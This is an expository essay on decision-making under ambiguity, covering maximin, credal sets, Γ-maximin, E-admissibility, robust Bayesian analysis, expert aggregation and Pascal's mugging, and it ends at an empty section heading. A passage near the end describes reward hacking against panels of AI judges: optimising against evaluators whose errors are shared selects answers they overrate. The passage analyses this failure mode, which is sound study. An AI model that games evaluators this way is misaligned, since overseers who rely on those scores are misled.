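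A wider set is more likely to contain the truth but guarantees less. In Ellsberg's urn, a bet on black guarantees 2.22 if we assume there are at least 20 black balls, but nothing if we assume only what the experimenter has told us.

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, argued that maximin would lead to absurd decisions and that people should maximise expected utility instead. A familiar example is a person who turns down a much better job in another city because the plane might crash on the way. Harsanyi was criticising the philosopher John Rawls, whose theory of justice imagines people using maximin to choose the principles of their society without knowing their own place in it. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, had already called the maximin criterion of justice and the maximin rule for uncertainty "two very different things".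 He offered reasons for the criterion that don't depend on the rule, so they may protect his theory of justice but don't defend maximin as a way to make decisions under uncertainty.

A better defence is that a crash is an outcome within a hypothesis, like an unlucky roll of a die. Suppose the new job is worth 10, staying at home is worth 2, dying is worth −100,000, and the probability of a crash is somewhere between one in ten million and one in a million. The lowest expected value of flying is then about 9.9, so the person takes the job. They would stay at home only if the set included a crash probability above about 1 in 12,500. Harsanyi's objection is therefore very strong against a rule that ranks options by their worst outcome, but it is strong against the worst-case rule over hypotheses only to the extent that the most extreme hypothesis in the set is unreasonable.

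### From unanimous judgements to a full ranking

Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues offer a different justification, based on what a person can defend to others. They call a choice "objectively rational" if the person can convince others that it is right, and "subjectively rational" if others can't convince the person that it is wrong. For objective rationality they use Truman Bewley's unanimity rule, under which option f is at least as good as option g if its expected utility is at least as high under every prior in the set.

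If the weight of H3 is again between 0.05 and 0.2, and H1 is twice as likely as H2, Bold's average falls from 7.23 to 2.93 across the range and Middle's from 5.43 to 4.73, while Safe's is always 2. Everyone who accepts the range should agree that Bold and Middle are better than Safe. But Bold has the higher average under some of these priors and Middle under others, so unanimity doesn't rank them, and the person still has to pick one.

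Two conditions link the partial ranking to the final choice. Under Consistency, the person follows the unanimous ranking wherever there is one. Under Default to Certainty, the person strictly prefers a guaranteed option to an uncertain one unless the uncertain one is unanimously at least as good. Bold is unanimously at least as good as a guaranteed payoff of 2.93, its lowest average. This isn't true for any higher guaranteed payoff, so the person would rather have a guaranteed 3, for example, than Bold. Bold is therefore worth exactly 2.93 to them. By the same reasoning, Middle is worth 4.73, and they choose Middle.

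Gilboa and colleagues prove that this works in general. The unanimous ranking has to satisfy the full independence axiom and some basic conditions, while the final ranking only has to be complete, transitive and continuous. The two linking conditions then imply the worst-case rule over the same set of priors. Uncertainty aversion follows from the theorem's assumptions instead of being an axiom. The result also addresses a weakness of the 1986 theorem, because the set consists of the priors that the person can't rule out by argument.

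The argument depends mostly on Default to Certainty, though, and someone who doubts the worst-case rule will doubt that assumption too. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is extreme when the set represents hard evidence, and they discuss weaker alternatives. With Consistency alone, a person could pick the weight 0.1 from the range, take the average and choose Bold, and nobody could prove them wrong. Both the worst-case rule and a Bayesian mixture are ways to complete the unanimous ranking.

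### When no hypothesis is the true world

Blackwell and Dubins proved one of the results that depend on realizability. If the true environment has positive prior weight, a Bayesian's predictions eventually match what happens under the policy they are following. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) explains what can go wrong when it has none. The essay introduces infra-Bayesianism, Vanessa Kosoy's theory of learning agents in which a hypothesis can be a set of distributions.

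In one of Gelb's examples, a forecaster believes that a sequence of flips comes from a coin with a fixed bias and considers every bias equally likely. After h heads in n flips, the forecaster's probability of heads is (h + 1)/(n + 2). If the flips alternate between heads and tails, this probability settles near 1/2, which is a tolerable approximation. The forecaster does worse if the sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. At the end of each run, they give a probability of about 2/3 to the side that won't appear in the next run. They favour the wrong side for the first 5 flips of the run of 16, and for the first 11 flips of the run of 32. The log-loss guarantee for mixtures doesn't help much, because no fixed bias predicts this sequence well.

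Aryal and colleagues doubted that realizability can hold for an agent that is part of the world it models, and Gelb gives a reason. An agent can't hold a hypothesis that needs more computation than the agent has, and a world that contains the agent is more complex than the agent. The same problem arises when agents model each other. If Omega has a perfect model of Bob, Bob can't have a perfect model of Omega, because that model would have to include a perfect model of Bob himself.

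A reader commenting on the essay questions whether this matters for learning. Suppose a learner must find out which of two functions it faces. One gives the size of the largest group of mutually connected points in a network, and the other gives the size of the largest group with no connections between its points. Both are very hard to compute in general, but the learner can tell them apart by asking about a network in which every point is connected to every other. The first function then gives the number of points, and the second gives 1. The person replying accepts the example but calls such cases contrived, and finds it implausible that anyone could write down a class of hypotheses that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the universe.

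The essay then describes a Bayesian whom a better predictor, Omega, can exploit. There are two yes-no questions, and the answer to each is "yes" with probability 1/2. Omega chooses which one to ask. The Bayesian may bet on "yes", bet on "no" or refuse, and gains $1.10 for a correct answer and loses $1 for a wrong one. Omega is good at predicting both the true answers and the Bayesian's answers.

Bob is a Bayesian who assumes that his answer has no influence on the truth. He thinks at least one of the two possible answers to each question has a probability of 1/2 or more, so he expects to gain at least 5 cents and bets. But the answers he would give to the two questions are both correct only a quarter of the time. In the other three quarters, Omega can ask a question he gets wrong. His true expected value is 1/4 × 1.10 − 3/4 × 1, a loss of 47.5 cents per round.

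Ingrid uses the worst-case rule. Her set contains every distribution in which each answer is "yes" half the time, with no restriction on how Omega picks the question. If she plans to say "yes" to both questions, the set includes a distribution in which Omega asks a question whose answer is "no" whenever such a question exists, and her expected value under it is again −47.5 cents. For every other fixed plan to bet, the set includes a similar distribution under which she expects to lose money. She refuses, because refusing is worth 0.

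Ingrid would do better still with a coin that Omega can't predict. If she tosses it after hearing the question and lets it decide her answer, she is right half the time under every distribution in her set and gains 5 cents per round on average. Under the worst-case rule she should do this, while Bob has no reason to. If Omega can also predict the coin, Ingrid should still refuse.

A Bayesian can reply that Bob's mistake is in his prior, not in the averaging. If he gave some weight to the hypothesis that Omega picks questions he will get wrong, he would soon learn from a run of losses to stop betting. That is correct, but he would have to think of the hypothesis first. Ingrid doesn't need a model of Omega, because her set fixes only the frequency of the answers and leaves everything else open. Such a partial description can be true even when nobody could write down a complete one. This is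 the best reason to combine hypotheses by the worst case when the world contains agents as capable as the decision maker, although what such an agent can learn over time is a further question. Ingrid's description still has to be true. If she had assumed that Omega picks the question by tossing a coin, she would have bet and lost just as Bob does.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain Ellsberg's choices as a habit that serves people well when an opponent may have manipulated the odds, but that they misapply in experiments where nobody could have done so. On their account, Ingrid is right to refuse Omega's bets, but a person who avoids the black balls in Ellsberg's urn is making a mistake.

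## How do credal sets and robust Bayes use the same hypotheses?

If someone thinks that H3 has a weight between 0.05 and 0.2, and that H1 is twice as likely as H2, their beliefs form a credal set. Several rules exist for choosing an action with such a set. Robust Bayesian statisticians work with the same kind of set.

### Lower and upper expectations

If p is the weight of H3, Bold averages 8.67 − 28.67p, Middle averages 5.67 − 4.67p, and Safe is always worth 2. Each average is linear in p, so its lowest and highest values are at the ends of p's range.

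| | Lower expectation (p = 0.2) | Upper expectation (p = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 2.93 | 7.23 |
| Middle | 4.73 | 5.43 |
| Safe | 2 | 2 |

The upper expectation is the largest expected value over the credal set. It equals minus the lower expectation of the same values with their signs reversed, so a theory needs only one of the two. Troffaes follows the statistician Peter Walley in reading them as prices. On this reading, a person with these beliefs would buy whatever Bold brings in for up to 2.93, sell it for 7.23 or more, and do neither at prices in between.

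In a larger problem, each belief, such as "H3 has a weight of at most 0.2", is still a linear constraint on the weights, and a linear program finds the lower expectation. With finitely many constraints and hypotheses, checking the corners of the set is enough. If the person above has no view on how the remaining weight divides between H1 and H2, the set has four corners instead of two. Bold's lower expectation then drops to 0.8 and Middle's to 4.2, both at the corner where H2 has a weight of 0.8 and H3 has 0.2.

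Lower expectations don't subtract like ordinary averages. Bold's average minus Middle's is 3 − 24p, which runs from 1.8 down to −1.8 over the original range. Swapping Middle for Bold and swapping Bold for Middle therefore both have a lower expectation of −1.8, so the person wouldn't pay to swap either way. But Middle's lower expectation is 1.8 higher than Bold's. The main rules for credal sets disagree partly because some compare the two actions' lower expectations and others are based on the swap.

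### Three rules on the same table

Γ-maximin picks the action with the highest lower expectation, which here is Middle.

Isaac Levi's rule, E-admissibility (the E is for "expectation"), permits every action that is best under at least one distribution in the set. Bold is best when p is below 0.125 and Middle when it is above, so the rule permits both. Safe is not best anywhere in the range.

Walley's rule, maximality, rejects an action only if some other single action has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set. It rejects only Safe, so it also leaves Bold and Middle.

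All three rules reject Safe, the action that the worst-case rule picked. Γ-maximin still takes a minimum, so the change comes entirely from the narrower set. If we keep the lower limit on p at 0.05 and raise the upper limit, Γ-maximin picks Bold until the upper limit reaches 0.125, then Middle until it reaches 11/14 (about 0.79), and only then Safe. Under this rule, a person who is sure that H3 is less likely than not never chooses Safe, however vague their other beliefs are. At the weights in the original table, choosing Middle instead of Bold loses 0.6 on average, while choosing Safe instead of Bold loses 3.8. Much of what people dislike about the worst-case rule therefore comes from letting a single hypothesis have all the weight.

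Safe guarantees 2, but Middle's 4.73 is only an average over hypotheses. Middle earns 1 if H3 is true, so its average is little reassurance to someone who can't survive on 1.

Schervish and colleagues point out that the set also has to be closed for Γ-maximin to respect unanimity. Suppose p can be anything from 0.05 up to, but not including, 0.125. Bold is better than Middle under every distribution in the set. But both averages approach 5.08 as p approaches 0.125, so the two actions have the same greatest lower bound and Γ-maximin ranks them equally.

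### Six bets on one coin

E-admissibility and maximality always agree when there are only two options, and they happen to agree in the table. Troffaes shows that they can differ, using a coin whose probability of heads is between 0.28 and 0.7.

| Bet | Heads | Tails | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 | 2.88 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 |
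| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 | 2.30 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 | 2.78 |

Γ-maximin picks bet 5. Its optimistic counterpart, Γ-maximax, picks the bet with the highest upper expectation, which is bet 2. E-admissibility permits bets 1, 2 and 3, because bet 2 is best if the probability of heads is below 0.4, bet 3 is best between 0.4 and 2/3, and bet 1 is best above 2/3. Maximality permits these three and bet 5. It rejects bet 6 because bet 1 is slightly better across the whole range, by at least 0.02. Interval dominance rejects a bet only if its upper expectation is below another bet's lower expectation, so it removes only bet 4.

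Troffaes proves that this nesting holds in general: every E-admissible option is maximal, and every maximal option survives interval dominance. The Γ-maximin option is always maximal, but it need not be E-admissible. Bet 5 isn't, because no single probability of heads makes it the best bet.

Troffaes takes this as a reason to doubt bet 5. Choosing bet 2 with probability 1/5 and bet 3 with probability 4/5 is worth 2.4 on either heads or tails, so this randomised choice between two E-admissible bets is better than bet 5's certain 2.35 whatever the coin's bias. The objection to Γ-maximin is weaker than it looks. If the person can randomise, Γ-maximin picks this same mixture, and if they can't, the mixture isn't an alternative to bet 5. Schervish and colleagues cite a theorem of Walley's that E-admissibility and maximality coincide when randomised options are available and the credal set is closed.

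The rules also differ in how much computing they need. With n options, interval dominance requires computing 2n lower and upper expectations, while maximality requires n² − n. For 100 options, that is 200 and 9,900. Troffaes suggests using interval dominance to eliminate bad options before applying a stricter rule.

### Should a rule leave the choice open?

Γ-maximin usually selects one action, even for someone who knows nothing. E-admissibility and maximality often leave several, and a person who has to act may find "Bold or Middle" unhelpful. Troffaes sees an advantage in these two rules: more precise beliefs never add to the permitted options, so the number of options left reflects how far the person's beliefs narrow the choice. Γ-maximin lacks this property, since narrowing the set from all weightings to the range 0.05 to 0.2 replaces Safe with Middle.

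Schervish and colleagues compare the rules on independence, the axiom of expected utility theory that Γ-maximin violates. If E-admissibility permits neither of two options, it also permits no randomisation between them. In the earlier example, one action pays 1 under H1 only, another pays 1 under H2 only, and a third always pays 0.4. If the weight on H1 can be anywhere from 1/4 to 3/4, Γ-maximin ranks the third action above each of the other two, whose lowest expectation is 0.25. But it ranks a fair coin flip between those two above the third.

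E-admissibility has its own oddity, which is that what it permits depends on the whole menu and can't be worked out by comparing pairs. In this example, a person offered only the 0.4 and the action that pays under H1 may take the 0.4, because it is better when H1's weight is below 0.4. By symmetry, they may also take it over the action that pays under H2. When all three are on offer, one of the risky actions is always worth at least 0.5, so the 0.4 is no longer permitted. Γ-maximin gives each action a score that doesn't depend on what else is available.

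*Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* (Nehring, 2009) defends this kind of dependence. Nehring agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that existing theories fail to show that Ellsberg's choices are rational, and proposes that a person with imprecise beliefs should aim for robust choices instead of avoiding ambiguity. Nehring argues that robust choice inherently depends on the menu and may legitimately break the usual consistency conditions. Aversion to ambiguity appears only when theorists impose those conditions on robust choice, and Nehring calls the result "semi-rational".

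Sequential decisions are the other point of dispute. Seidenfeld (2004), in *A contrast between two decision rules*, compared Γ-maximin with E-admissibility and, according to Troffaes's summary, argued against Γ-maximin for sequential problems. The person who would pay up to 3.33 not to learn whether Ellsberg's ball is yellow illustrates the problem. Free information never has negative value under a single prior, so a plan that includes such a payment is not optimal under any prior in the set, and E-admissibility never permits it.

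But this holds only if the person chooses whole plans. Elga's pair of bets on rain causes trouble for E-admissibility when the person chooses one bet at a time. If the probability of rain ranges from 10% to 80%, refusing Bet A is permissible, since some probabilities in the range make it a bad bet, and the same is true of Bet B. Refusing both is not permissible as a plan, because accepting both earns $5 for certain. A person who takes any permissible option at each step can therefore end up refusing both bets, a plan they would have rejected at the start.

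In Levi's theory, the decision maker first applies E-admissibility, then chooses among the remaining options by other considerations, such as how secure each one is. If security means the lowest possible payoff, this gives Middle on the table, where the lowest payoff is 1, against −20 for Bold, and bet 3 on the coin, where it is 2, against 0 for bets 1 and 2. Γ-maximin also gives Middle on the table, but it gives bet 5 on the coin. Levi's order seems more defensible, since it uses caution only to choose between options that some reasonable weighting already supports. People who care mainly about what they can be sure of may still prefer Γ-maximin. Bradley's *How to Choose Among Choice Functions* collects further properties that distinguish these rules, and Troffaes concludes that the right rule depends on the decision maker's goals and on the size of the problem.

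### Reporting how far a conclusion moves

A statistician may not want to choose an action. Berger, in *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis*, defines the subject as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. Lavine (1987), in *Prior Influence in Bayesian Statistics*, quotes Berger's underlying position that an answer is good only if it would roughly equal the Bayesian answer for any reasonable model and prior.

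The usual method is to pick a class of priors, compute the lowest and highest values of a quantity over that class, and report both. With p between 0.05 and 0.2, Middle's advantage over Safe is between 2.73 and 3.43, so an analyst can recommend Middle over Safe without choosing a single prior. The choice between Bold and Middle still depends on the prior, specifically on whether p is above 0.125.

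Ruggeri (2018) gives the numbers for an example from Berger's 1985 textbook. An expert thinks an unknown quantity has an even chance of being between −1 and 1, and that its distribution is symmetric around 0, with values closer to 0 more likely. A normal distribution with variance 2.19 fits these beliefs, and so does a Cauchy distribution, which has much heavier tails. A statistician then takes one measurement, with normally distributed noise of variance 1, and computes the posterior mean.

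| Measurement | Posterior mean, normal prior | Posterior mean, Cauchy prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 1.37 | 1.27 |
| 4.5 | 3.09 | 4.09 |
| 10 | 6.87 | 9.80 |

The two priors give nearly the same estimate when the measurement is 2, but their estimates differ by almost 3 when it is 10. The normal prior always pulls the estimate about 31% of the way from the measurement back to 0. The Cauchy prior gives large values much more probability, so the estimate stays close to a surprising measurement. Nothing the expert said distinguishes the two priors, and a statistician who had tried only one wouldn't know that the answer depended on the choice.

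### Which priors belong in the class?

Pericchi (1998), in *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness*, distinguishes two interpretations of a class of priors. Sensitivity analysis treats it as a class of reasonable priors, so each member must be a belief that someone could sensibly hold. The theory of upper and lower probabilities treats it as a reasonable class of priors, so only the bounds matter and individual members may look strange. The calculations are much the same, but the interpretation affects which priors an analyst includes.

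Pericchi lists Berger's four requirements for a class of priors. It should be easy to specify and interpret, easy to compute with, large enough to reflect the real uncertainty, and usable when there are many unknowns. These requirements conflict. Varying one or two parameters of a standard distribution is simple but may leave out the variation that matters. In the last example, fixing the normal prior's quartiles would also fix its variance, so there would be nothing left to vary. Fixing only the probabilities of a few intervals is natural for an expert, but it allows very wild priors.

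The class of all priors is usually useless for learning. A prior weight of 0 on H3 stays at 0 whatever the evidence, and a prior weight of 1 stays at 1 unless the evidence rules H3 out entirely. So the weight of H3 ranges from 0 to 1 both before and after almost any experiment. Pericchi describes a compromise called near-ignorance, which uses a class of priors that is completely uninformative about the main question beforehand but still allows learning. For an unknown location, one such class contains distributions of the same shape and width, one centred at each possible point.

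Even classes of priors that look restrictive can give useless ranges. Owhadi and Scovel (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, study classes that fix only finitely many features of the prior. Suppose H3 has a weight of 0.1 and an instrument reports so many decimal places that every exact reading has a probability of about one in a million under each hypothesis. Lowering the probability of one reading to zero under H1 and H2 hardly changes those hypotheses, but if that reading occurs, the posterior weight of H3 is 1 instead of 0.1. If the class of priors covers slightly altered hypotheses like these, the upper bound on H3's posterior weight is 1. Altering H3 in the same way instead gives a lower bound of 0. Owhadi and Scovel attribute the problem to the analyst looking for the extreme priors after seeing the data, which may have been extremely improbable under the priors that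 set the bounds.

### Choosing against the worst prior

The second use of robust Bayes is to pick the decision that does best under its worst prior in the class. This is Γ-maximin again, which statisticians who work with losses call Γ-minimax.

When data will arrive before the decision, an analyst can apply the worst-case rule in two ways. They can choose a complete plan in advance that minimises average loss under the worst prior, or wait for the data and then minimise the worst posterior expected loss. The two give the same decisions for a single prior but generally not for a class of priors, as *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) points out. For example, a person may bet on black before learning that Ellsberg's ball isn't yellow, and on red afterwards.

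### A base prior with some error in it

One class gives a particularly simple formula. An analyst starts with a base prior, π₀, and allows for an error of size ε in it. The class contains every prior of the form

π = (1 − ε)π₀ + εq

where q is a "contamination". If q can be any distribution over the hypotheses, the score follows in two steps. The value of action a is linear in the weights, so its average under π is

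(1 − ε) × (average of a under π₀) + ε × (average of a under q)

The first part doesn't depend on q. The second is lowest when q puts all its weight on the hypothesis where a does worst, which makes it the worst-case score. The lower expectation of a is therefore

(1 − ε) × average + ε × worst case

Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026) prove the version for losses in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* and note that ε can stand for the probability that the source of the information is unreliable. The formula gives the Bayesian mixture when ε = 0 and the worst-case rule when ε = 1.

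With the original weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 as the base prior, Bold scores 5.8 − 25.8ε, Middle scores 5.2 − 4.2ε and Safe scores 2. Bold is best for ε below about 0.028, Middle from there to about 0.76, and Safe above that. So a person who thinks there is even a 3% chance that the weights came from an unreliable source, and who plans for the worst in that case, should give up Bold. They should choose Safe only if they put that chance above about 76%.

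These thresholds are equivalent to the earlier ones. Bold and Middle both do worst under H3, so the worst contamination raises H3's weight from 0.1 to 0.1 + 0.9ε and leaves H1 twice as likely as H2. H3's weight is 0.125 at ε = 0.028 and about 0.79 at ε = 0.76. In problems where the worst hypothesis differs between actions, no single adjusted prior reproduces all the scores.

Allowing every possible contamination often makes the class of priors too broad. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, also consider contaminations that are symmetric with a single peak, and ones that leave the whole prior with a single peak. Most of their paper is instead about selecting the prior in the class that best fits the observed data and continuing with that one. The formula also fails when an action's possible loss is unbounded, because any ε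 above zero then makes the score infinitely bad. Chen and colleagues avoid this in optimization problems by confining the contamination to a bounded region that holds most of the data.

### Experts who each hold a set

The weights may also describe trust in experts. Crès, Gilboa and Vieille (2010), in *Aggregation of Multiple Prior Opinions*, ask how to combine the advice of experts who disagree about a probability, such as that of rapid global warming. If nine experts put the probability at 0.4 and one puts it at 0.1, a very cautious person might keep the whole range from 0.1 to 0.4. But they would keep the same range if nine experts said 0.1 and one said 0.4, so this method discards most of what the experts told them.

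Crès and colleagues propose a set Λ (lambda) of possible weightings of the experts. If the lone expert gets a weight between 0.05 and 0.2 and the other nine share the rest, the probability ranges from 0.34 to 0.385 in the first case and from 0.115 to 0.16 in the second.

The experts may themselves have imprecise beliefs. Suppose that expert A puts the weight of H3 between 0.05 and 0.1, expert B puts it between 0.1 and 0.3, and both think H1 is twice as likely as H2. We give B a weight between 0.25 and 0.5. There are two ways to score Bold:

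- Ask each expert for Bold's lower expectation, which is 5.8 for A and 0.07 for B, and take the lowest weighted average of these two numbers. With equal weights this is 2.93.
- Ask for the experts' full sets and form every weighted average of a prior from A and a prior from B. The weight of H3 then ranges from 0.0625 to 0.2, and Bold's lowest average over that range is also 2.93.

Crès and colleagues prove that the two methods always agree. No expert has a negative weight, so for any given weights, the weighted average is lowest when each expert's value is lowest. Minimising within each expert first therefore gives the same result as minimising all at once. The experts need only report how they value each option, not their sets of priors.

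The main theorem identifies which assumption leads to this rule. Unanimity isn't enough, since it only requires the decision maker to prefer one act to another whenever every expert does. Suppose one expert thinks state 1 is at least as likely as state 2, and the other thinks the reverse. A decision maker could keep only the belief that both experts allow, which is exactly 50:50. This satisfies unanimity, but it leaves the decision maker with a single probability when each expert allowed a range.

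Crès and colleagues rule this out with an axiom called Expert Uncertainty Aversion. If every expert values an act at least as highly as a weighted average of their values for some other acts, so must the decision maker. Take a bet that pays 1 in state 1 and another that pays 1 in state 2. Each expert values one bet at 0.5 and the other at 0, for an average of 0.25, so both prefer a certain 0.3 to that average. The 50:50 decision maker violates the axiom by valuing both bets at 0.5, for an average above 0.3. They prove that if everyone has the same utility function and ranks acts by their lower expectations, the axiom holds exactly when the decision maker uses some closed convex set Λ in the way described above.

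Hypotheses can take the place of the experts in the theorem. If each hypothesis is a single distribution, Λ is a credal set over the hypotheses. But the theorem also covers hypotheses that are themselves sets, like Ingrid's partial description of Omega's questions. A person can give such hypotheses exact weights, so that all the caution comes from the hypotheses themselves, or can be unsure of the weights as well. The theorem doesn't determine how large Λ should be. Crès and colleagues let it reflect both the decision maker's aversion to uncertainty and what they know about the experts' reliability, so two people with the same information may reasonably use different sets.

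## What happens when one hypothesis is bad, or all share a mistake?

The worst-case rule is very sensitive to a single bad hypothesis, such as one that describes no possible world, and it does not protect against a mistake that all the hypotheses share.

### A hypothesis counts in full at any weight

Adding a hypothesis g to the set changes the worst-case score of action a to

new score of a = min(old score of a, V_g(a))

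The score either stays the same or falls. The weight of g doesn't appear in the formula, so a hypothesis with a weight of one in a billion counts as much as one with a weight of 0.9. Under the mixture, if g gets weight w and the other weights shrink in proportion, the score of a changes by

w × (V_g(a) − old average of a)

which is small when w is small, unless the payoff is very large.

One advantage of ignoring weights is that the minimum stays the same if H3 is listed twice under different names, whereas equal weighting would count H3 twice. But every hypothesis must then be credible enough to include, because the lowest value may come from a mislabelled training example or from a model that assigns zero probability to events nobody has seen yet. Dropping hypotheses below some weight could help, but the decision maker would then need weights.

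### Three changes to the table

The table below shows three separate changes to the original example. It also includes minimax regret, the rule of choosing the action whose largest regret is smallest. An action's regret under a hypothesis is how far it falls short of the best action under that hypothesis.

| | Original | H4 added | H5 added | H1 lowered by 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest value of Bold | −20 | −20 | −100 | −20 |
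| Lowest value of Middle | 1 | 1 | −100 | −24 |
| Lowest value of Safe | 2 | −50 | −100 | −28 |
| Worst-case choice | Safe | Middle | three-way tie | Bold |
| Mixture choice | Bold | Bold | Bold | Bold |
| Minimax regret choice | Middle | Middle | Middle | Middle |

Under H4, which has a weight of 0.001, Bold scores 10, Middle scores 6 and Safe scores −50. Safe's worst-case score falls by 52, so the worst-case rule switches from Safe to Middle. Safe's average falls by only 0.052, and the mixture still picks Bold. At the original weights Middle is a better choice than Safe, so the bad hypothesis happens to help here. If Middle also scored −50 under H4, the worst-case rule would pick Bold.

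Every action has a value of −100 under H5, so all three tie, as they did under the earlier hypothesis that gave every action −50. Breaking the tie by the second-lowest value would make the rule choose Safe again, but this fix is fragile. If Bold had a value of −99.99 under H5, there would be no tie to break, and the rule would choose Bold because of a difference of 0.01.

Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, gave axioms for maximin, the worst-case rule. Puppe and Schlag (2006) show that these axioms single out maximin only if the payoffs possible under different hypotheses overlap. If the payoffs under one hypothesis are always lower than those under all the others, a rule that ignores that hypothesis can also satisfy the axioms. A defender of the worst case can therefore use this result to justify ignoring H5, but not H4, because Bold's payoff is as high under H4 as under H1.

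The last change subtracts 30 from every payoff under H1. No action can avoid this loss, and Bold is still 4 better than Middle and 8 better than Safe if H1 is true. Yet the worst-case choice moves from Safe, the most cautious action, to Bold, the least cautious. Subtracting more than 1 is enough to move the choice to Middle, and subtracting more than 26 moves it to Bold. The worst-case rule therefore violates Milnor's condition of column linearity, which requires that adding a constant to every payoff under one hypothesis not change the choice.

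When dividing goods between people, it is reasonable to care most about whoever is worst off, since all of them exist. It is harder to defend caring most about the hypothesis under which a decision maker is worst off, because only one hypothesis is true and the payoffs already include how bad each outcome is.

Minimax regret picks Middle in every column. The largest shortfalls in the original table are 22 for Bold, 4 for Middle and 8 for Safe. A payoff that is the same for every action cancels out of the shortfalls, so H5 and the tax have no effect, and H4 only raises Safe's largest shortfall to 60. But minimax regret ignores weights too. Adding a hypothesis with a weight of 0.001 would change the choice to Safe if Middle's payoff under it were 30 lower than that of the other two actions.

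### Small weights and huge payoffs

The mixture is protected from H4 only because −50 is fairly small in magnitude. If the payoff for Safe under H4 were 10,000 instead, Safe's average would be about 12, compared with 5.8 for Bold, and a hypothesis with a weight of one in a thousand would determine the choice. At a weight of one in a million, a payoff of about 3.8 million would have the same effect.

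Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, raised this problem for an AI system that calculates small probabilities instead of dismissing them. Its actions could depend almost entirely on tiny differences between the tiny probabilities of scenarios with vast stakes. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, presented the problem as a dialogue in which an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. When Pascal doubts the promise, the mugger makes a bigger one. If Pascal's doubts grow more slowly than the promises, he eventually has to hand over the wallet.

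A large promised gain doesn't change the worst-case rule's advice. If Bold paid 10 million under H1, the rule would still recommend Safe. A threat can change it, however. Suppose a stranger tells someone playing Safe to pay 1 or be reduced to −100. Paying leaves them with 1 for certain, so the rule recommends paying if the set includes the hypothesis that the threat is real, however implausible that is. The mixture recommends paying only if that hypothesis has a weight above 1/102, or about 1%. For a threat of −1,000,000, the threshold is about one in a million. The worst-case rule would recommend refusing if the set also included a hypothesis under which paying leads to −200, so its advice depends on which disasters someone thought of and how bad they made them.

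Every theory has implications that are hard to accept in such cases. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2020) prove that every theory of uncertain prospects is reckless, timid or non-transitive. Suppose a person starts with a guaranteed prize and can repeatedly trade it for a vastly larger one with a 1% smaller chance of winning. After 1,000 trades, the chance of winning is about 1 in 23,000. Someone who thinks every trade is an improvement has to accept the whole series, which is reckless, or deny that "better than" is transitive. Someone who refuses one of the trades gives up an enormous gain to avoid a tiny extra risk, which is timid. A mixture with unbounded payoffs is reckless. The worst-case rule is extremely timid, because no gain under one hypothesis can make up for even a slightly lower minimum.

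With unbounded payoffs, the average may be infinite or undefined. Suppose hypothesis n has weight 1/2ⁿ and pays 2ⁿ. Each hypothesis adds 1 to the average, so the total is infinite. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) points out that a 50% chance of taking this gamble has the same infinite expected value as taking it for certain, although it is clearly worse. The problem is severe for an agent that gives some weight to every computable environment. De Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) proves that a computable utility function has finite expected values for such an agent only if it is bounded, because otherwise there are always hypotheses whose payoffs grow faster than their weights shrink. De Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) extends the problem to choosing policies and suggests a bounded utility function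 as the simplest repair.

If every policy can do arbitrarily badly, the worst-case rule scores them all at minus infinity and can't choose between them. Bounding the payoffs helps this rule less than it helps the mixture. If the set contains every computable environment, one of them gives the lowest possible payoff whatever the agent does, so all policies still tie, as they did with H5.

### A mistake that every hypothesis shares

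Suppose instead that every hypothesis overrates action a by the same amount, s(a). Then

min_h [V_h(a) + s(a)] = min_h V_h(a) + s(a)

The worst-case score and the average are both too high by s(a). If Safe is really worth −50 but H1, H2 and H3 all give it a value of 2, no way of combining the three will reveal the error.

Adding H4 would lower Safe's worst-case score, because the rule ignores weights and a single hypothesis that doesn't overrate Safe is enough to bring the score down. The mixture would hardly change. If H4 is true, it is the only hypothesis without the shared mistake, so the worst-case rule's sensitivity to it helps. Whether this sensitivity is good or bad in general depends on whether the odd hypothesis out is wrong or the only correct one, which the rule cannot determine.

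Agreement between the hypotheses doesn't rule out a shared mistake. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) study panels of AI judges that score answers, and prove that nobody can identify a shared error from the judges' scores alone. If every judge overrates an answer by 3, the scores are the same as if the answer were 3 better and the judges hadn't made that error. Disagreement measures only the part of the errors that differs between judges.

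When errors are partly shared, extra judges add little. If J judges have errors of equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, the average of their scores is only as accurate as the average of

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten AI judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five. In up to 28% of their comparisons between two systems, one system looked significantly better only because the analysis ignored shared errors.

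Searching for high scores makes the problem worse, because the best-scoring of K answers tends to be one that the judges overrate. Under assumptions about how often extreme errors occur, Afrin and Shihab show that the expected overrating is at most √(2v ln K), apart from a constant offset, where v measures the spread of the panel's average error. If v is the variance, this term is 2.6 standard deviations for 32 answers and 4.3 for 12,500.

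### Testing the minimum against the mean

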